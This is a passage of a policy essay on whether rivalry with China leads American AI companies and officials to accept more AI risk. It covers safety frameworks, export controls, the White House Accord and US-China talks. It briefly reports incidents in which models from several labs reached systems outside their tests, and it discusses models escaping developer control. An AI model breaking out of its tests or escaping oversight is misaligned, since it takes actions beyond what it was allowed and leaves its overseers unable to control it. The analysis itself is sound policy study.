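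This condition limits the time American companies can gain for safety work to the length of their lead. Suppose they are six months ahead and slow down to three quarters of China's speed. China catches up after two years, and the Americans have gained six months. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", which would require a lead of at least a year or some way of slowing China as well. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he used the same essay to ask the US government to slow China by stopping sales to it of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

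Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that it will obey whichever government owns it. *America First* questions whether China would have to stop too. If no other country can build the most advanced models, the United States might be able to slow down alone without being overtaken.

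Wagman's view in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) is closer to Amodei's. She thinks restraint makes sense only if each country is confident that the other is restrained too. She argues that this confidence does not require trust, because the two governments could agree in advance on warning signs that would require both to slow down, and make cheating easy enough to detect that it would not be worthwhile.

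### Competition, China, politics or experience

Commercial competition explains more of these changes than anything else. The exceptions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote into their frameworks concern other developers, and an Anthropic executive confirmed the motive in his interview with Time. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both companies were also preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell after Amodei's essay. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

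Calls for restraint can also be self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader most. But the companies trailing Anthropic also endorsed the idea, which is harder to explain by self-interest.

There is direct evidence of fear of China in only two cases, Google's decision on weapons and Amodei's condition. Amodei's condition also differs from the other changes because it limited a new offer of restraint, as nobody had previously promised to slow the whole industry.

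Politics has both weakened and strengthened companies' safety promises. Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory climate as one reason for rewriting its commitments, while OpenAI first slowed down when a senator was threatening to act. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also limit how far companies can retreat, by requiring the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

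We cannot tell whether AI companies accept less risk once a rival drops out, because none of the leading ones has. Anthropic has promised to be more careful if it is ever far enough ahead, as we would expect if a rival makes more risk worth taking. But it could be ahead in revenue for a long time without believing that it had a significant lead in technology.

There is no comparable AI company without rivals either, so the best substitute is to look at the changes that Anthropic did not attribute to competition. Anthropic narrowed the protection against insiders in its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet that standard. Its argument that insiders added little danger may well be right, but the timing suggests that a launch date can put pressure on a safety rule, much as a funding deadline did in the Osprey programme. Of the eight revisions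 Anthropic made to its policy between 2023 and July 2026, only those of October 2024 and February 2026 loosened its rules because of what other developers might do.

These companies were unusually open at the time about weighing competitors against danger, Anthropic in the policy itself and Amodei in his essay. But they were writing for customers, investors and politicians, and "we can't stop because the others won't" sounds better than "we can't afford to stop", though both may be true. Internal messages and board minutes would be better evidence.

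### A weaker promise or a riskier act

A company can weaken a promise without doing anything more dangerous. Anthropic has said it will maintain or improve the protections against biological and chemical misuse that it introduced in May 2025. But it gave up a commitment about future models, which would have made a difference only if a model was ready before its safeguards were. A company would be most tempted to go ahead in that situation, so the loss of the commitment could matter a great deal.

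The Hugging Face incident was dangerous, but it did not result from an exception for reckless competitors. Officials did not foresee the incident, so they cannot have chosen to accept it in order to beat a rival. They may have tested dangerous agents behind weak barriers because they were in a hurry, and competition may have caused that hurry, but only internal records could establish this.

OpenAI's conduct also shows that a company's promises can be a poor guide to its actions. It had reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was reckless, yet it stopped training twice within two months. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has proposed rules under which all developers would show that their safeguards work before their models pass agreed limits, because a company that holds back alone can lose ground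 to competitors. OpenAI had already held back alone by then, and it said this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

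## Does citing China lead governments to accept more AI risk?

A government, unlike a company, can make every developer in its territory hold back at the same time. If fear of China makes American officials accept more risk, we would expect them to loosen safety rules, or refuse to write any, and to cite China as the reason.

Both countries had joined China in signing a declaration at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It warned that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk.

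### From safety to opportunity

A year later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report. The recommendation dealt with contracts, money and supplies, and set no safety condition. But the commission only advises Congress, so it could not loosen a rule itself.

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks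 by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

Vance warned other countries against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. But he also argued that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and that large companies might want safety rules to keep out smaller ones. An official could hold these last two views even if their country had no foreign rival.

The rival is more prominent in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which begins with a race for global dominance. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". Yet the plan acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends more research on controlling AI systems and government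 tests for dangers to national security. This combination fits the fuller threshold formula, in which frightened leaders are more willing to pay for precautions that cost money but take no time.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, described in its fact sheet as "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". In the order, he described the United States as racing its adversaries for supremacy and said that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. This is the clearest case of officials citing a rival as a reason to attack existing rules, though they also cited the cost to business. Trump also called for a federal law to override state ones, except those that protect children. We would expect that exception if officials were trying to remove only the rules that slow the race, but it also makes political sense.

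The renaming of two government testing bodies is weaker evidence. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or free speech. They did not present the change as a response to China. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he told the centre to assess adversaries' AI as well as American models. Both bodies continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

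In February 2026, the American delegation to a summit in New Delhi promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration stressed security and "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk contrasts with the emphasis on safety at Bletchley Park.

### More caution under the same rivalry

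The American government then became more careful, although the competition with China had not eased. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Axios article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from rapid innovation "without guardrails in a bid to beat China".

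On 2 June Trump signed an order on government access to new AI models. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a framework under which developers would give the government their models up to 30 days before release. The law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), describes the scheme as voluntary and aimed at models with advanced hacking abilities, which the government would measure with classified tests.

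Ten days later the government placed binding export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which "effectively took" them off the market (Fortune, 2026). Officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security, and the models were available again by early July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

The government had stopped the country's leading AI company from selling its best products, which is hard to explain if officials would accept any danger to stay ahead of China. But fear of China may have been a reason to act. Governments use export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, and a model that is very good at hacking would be valuable to a rival's spies. In that case the officials were guarding against deliberate harm by other people, so we can infer less from their decision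 about how they would treat a model that might escape its developer's control.

The measures also cause little delay. Anthropic lost less than three weeks, and a company can train its next model during a 30-day wait before release. In the threshold formula, p* = qL / D, a short delay hardly changes q, the rival's extra chance of success. Even officials who greatly feared a Chinese victory could therefore have approved these delays to avoid a fairly small danger.

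The government finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. If the framework contains a limit on acceptable risk, outsiders will not be able to tell whether officials later change it.

### What the White House Accord commits anyone to

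On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name that Trump prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that developers of the most advanced models should set up:

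- Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should make sure its models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
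- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

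The accord has a clause about break-ins because it followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached systems outside their tests. It could do some good, since a board that receives an auditor's warning cannot later claim ignorance. But it doesn't require companies to stop or delay a model that fails an audit, or require officials to do anything.

Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. In his scenario, if every company devoted 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4 per cent. These figures depend on an assumed scenario, but they illustrate how much safety a government gives up when it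 asks for audits and lets the companies set the pace.

### Talking to Beijing

Four days before the accord, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to a dialogue on AI at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Official talks on AI safety had been on hold for two years. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese one uses "AI". But the White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

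Before the summit, officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, a mistake American officers had feared in 1957. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by itself, a prompt call from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating. The channel would not make the break-in less likely, though, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents either side would have to report.

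Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The results were thin, as Thorbecke (2026) complains in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China's official summary had one line on AI, which called for better communication and for technology that is "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. If both sides meant it, this is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

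The talks are some evidence that shared danger can restrain rivals, because neither government had to trust the other to start them. But neither has yet made a concession that would slow its own companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues for the modest aim of letting each side see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks that without this knowledge leaders "will understandably assume the worst" about each other's safety work, the assumption that gives rise to Tan's saviour premium.

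### Denying the danger or accepting it

The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump was asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter rules. He replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" who brought up scenarios that would not happen. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarises the exchange from a Reuters report in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Rendall and colleagues quote a shorter version of his view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

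Someone who thinks an accident will not happen does not recognise any risk he is taking, so he is not accepting it in order to beat China. He would go ahead with or without a rival. The American officers of 1957, by contrast, expected accidents and argued that the enemy justified more of them.

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, came closer to weighing one danger against the other. According to Chen, he acknowledged on the same day that AI needed guardrails to stop it from running out of control. But he said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and that losing the American edge over China would be a "national security threat". He did not say how likely either danger was, or how much of one he would accept to avoid the other.

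The distinction matters because evidence can change the mind of an official who denies a danger, but one who already knows the odds and accepts them has no reason to stop on hearing them again. The events of 2026 fit denial, or at least a low estimate of the danger, better than acceptance. Trump's government had promised to remove barriers, but within months of learning what Mythos could do, it tested models and restricted two of them. It has done much less about loss of control, where the worst outcome is still a prediction.

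Rivalry with China may still contribute to denial of the risk. An official who badly wants to win has a motive to disbelieve warnings that would slow the country down. In that case, the rivalry lowers the official's estimate of the risk rather than raising the amount of risk the official will accept. Trump may also believe something different from what he says in public. He set up a channel with China for AI incidents and signed an accord on models that break into other systems, so somebody in his government evidently thinks such things happen. Only private records could show whether Trump doubts the danger or just finds it useful to say he does.

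A government can also run a risk without denying or accepting it, by leaving the decision to someone else. Khlaaf and West argue that this has happened with AI. Governments have not agreed on how much harm from AI is tolerable, so AI companies and safety organisations have set their own limits. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to take it. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, with a design target 10,000 times stricter. AI has no comparable public limit, so nobody can show that fear of China has changed such a limit.

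### Who says there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that American companies, officials and others linked to the United States created much of the story of an AI race with China. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, because it could discourage cooperation and lead people to cut corners on safety. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors that describes technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race, and they quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

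Companies that want lighter rules at home and fewer foreign competitors have good reason to talk about China, whatever China is doing, though what they say may still be true. Zuckerberg would benefit from both. Thorbecke thinks that Silicon Valley's leaders point to China as the reason they cannot stop, although the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another.

People who see a real challenge from China can cite its government's 2017 announcement that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese companies have since produced models good enough to worry American companies. Thorbecke reports that one of them, Moonshot, deliberately reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. That would have been pointless if the model had been bad at hacking. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, fears a Chinese lead.

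Much of the disagreement is about what the two countries are racing towards. China is clearly competing to build, sell and use good AI. It is less clear that its government is racing to build superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. In the threshold formula, the harm from a rival's success, L, is enormous if the winner could dominate the world, but much smaller if the winner only sells more software. American officials who cite China's ordinary commercial competition to justify extreme risks are using evidence for the smaller L to support the larger one.

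Chinese officials mostly reject the idea of a race. After Amodei's essay, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Global Times that worry about China was pushing safety aside in American policy, according to Chen. Another analyst in the same article said that the United States could not hold back China's progress, which seems to treat the two countries as competitors. The Chinese government, for which Global Times speaks, would gain if Washington relaxed its limits on chip exports, so the paper has as much reason to play down the race as Zuckerberg has to emphasise it.

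Beijing is also suspicious of American talk of safety. In July Xi said that AI must always be under human control, but he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke reports that a social media account tied to the state broadcaster warned safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Rivalry with the United States may therefore lead Chinese officials to resist safety rules they would otherwise want.

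China's conduct on AI safety is improving from a low base. A government framework published in September lists loss of control among the dangers of AI, and officials plan a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke contrasts this with an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which developers published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests of extreme risks, and DeepSeek has paid another organisation to check whether one of its models could escape human control. Concordia AI, a research group, found that five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with at least one release over the past year, and that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI grew by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.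 American leaders who assume that China ignores safety are therefore overstating its carelessness, but by less than Beijing would like them to believe.

### How to measure the rhetoric

Rendall and colleagues support their claim that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States by quoting a commission, a chief executive and a president. Xin says that concern about China is "increasingly" shaping American policy but gives no figures. Quotations can show that powerful people talk this way, but not how common such talk is or whether it is growing faster than talk about AI in general.

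Researchers could fairly measure how often AI is described as a race with China by taking every document of a fixed kind, such as all congressional hearings on AI, and reporting the proportion that describe one. A simple count can rise just because officials talk about AI more. If they gave 10 speeches about AI in one year and 60 in another, and described a race with China in 2 of the first and 12 of the second, the number of race speeches would have risen sixfold while their share stayed at 20 per cent. Researchers would also need to separate descriptions of a race from other mentions of China, since a hearing about Chinese spies need not describe one. The people who classify the documents should not know their dates or authors. To test who promotes the idea of a race, they would have to apply the same rules to companies and officials in both countries, and to Chinese texts in the original,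 because official translations may be written for foreigners.

Even a perfect count of references to China would not answer the question by itself. Researchers would also have to compare it with a dated record of when governments loosened or tightened rules, to see which changed first. The United States has moved in both directions. In December 2025, officials cited the race with China as a reason to attack state AI laws. Six months later, while still talking about the race, they took two of the country's best models off the market.
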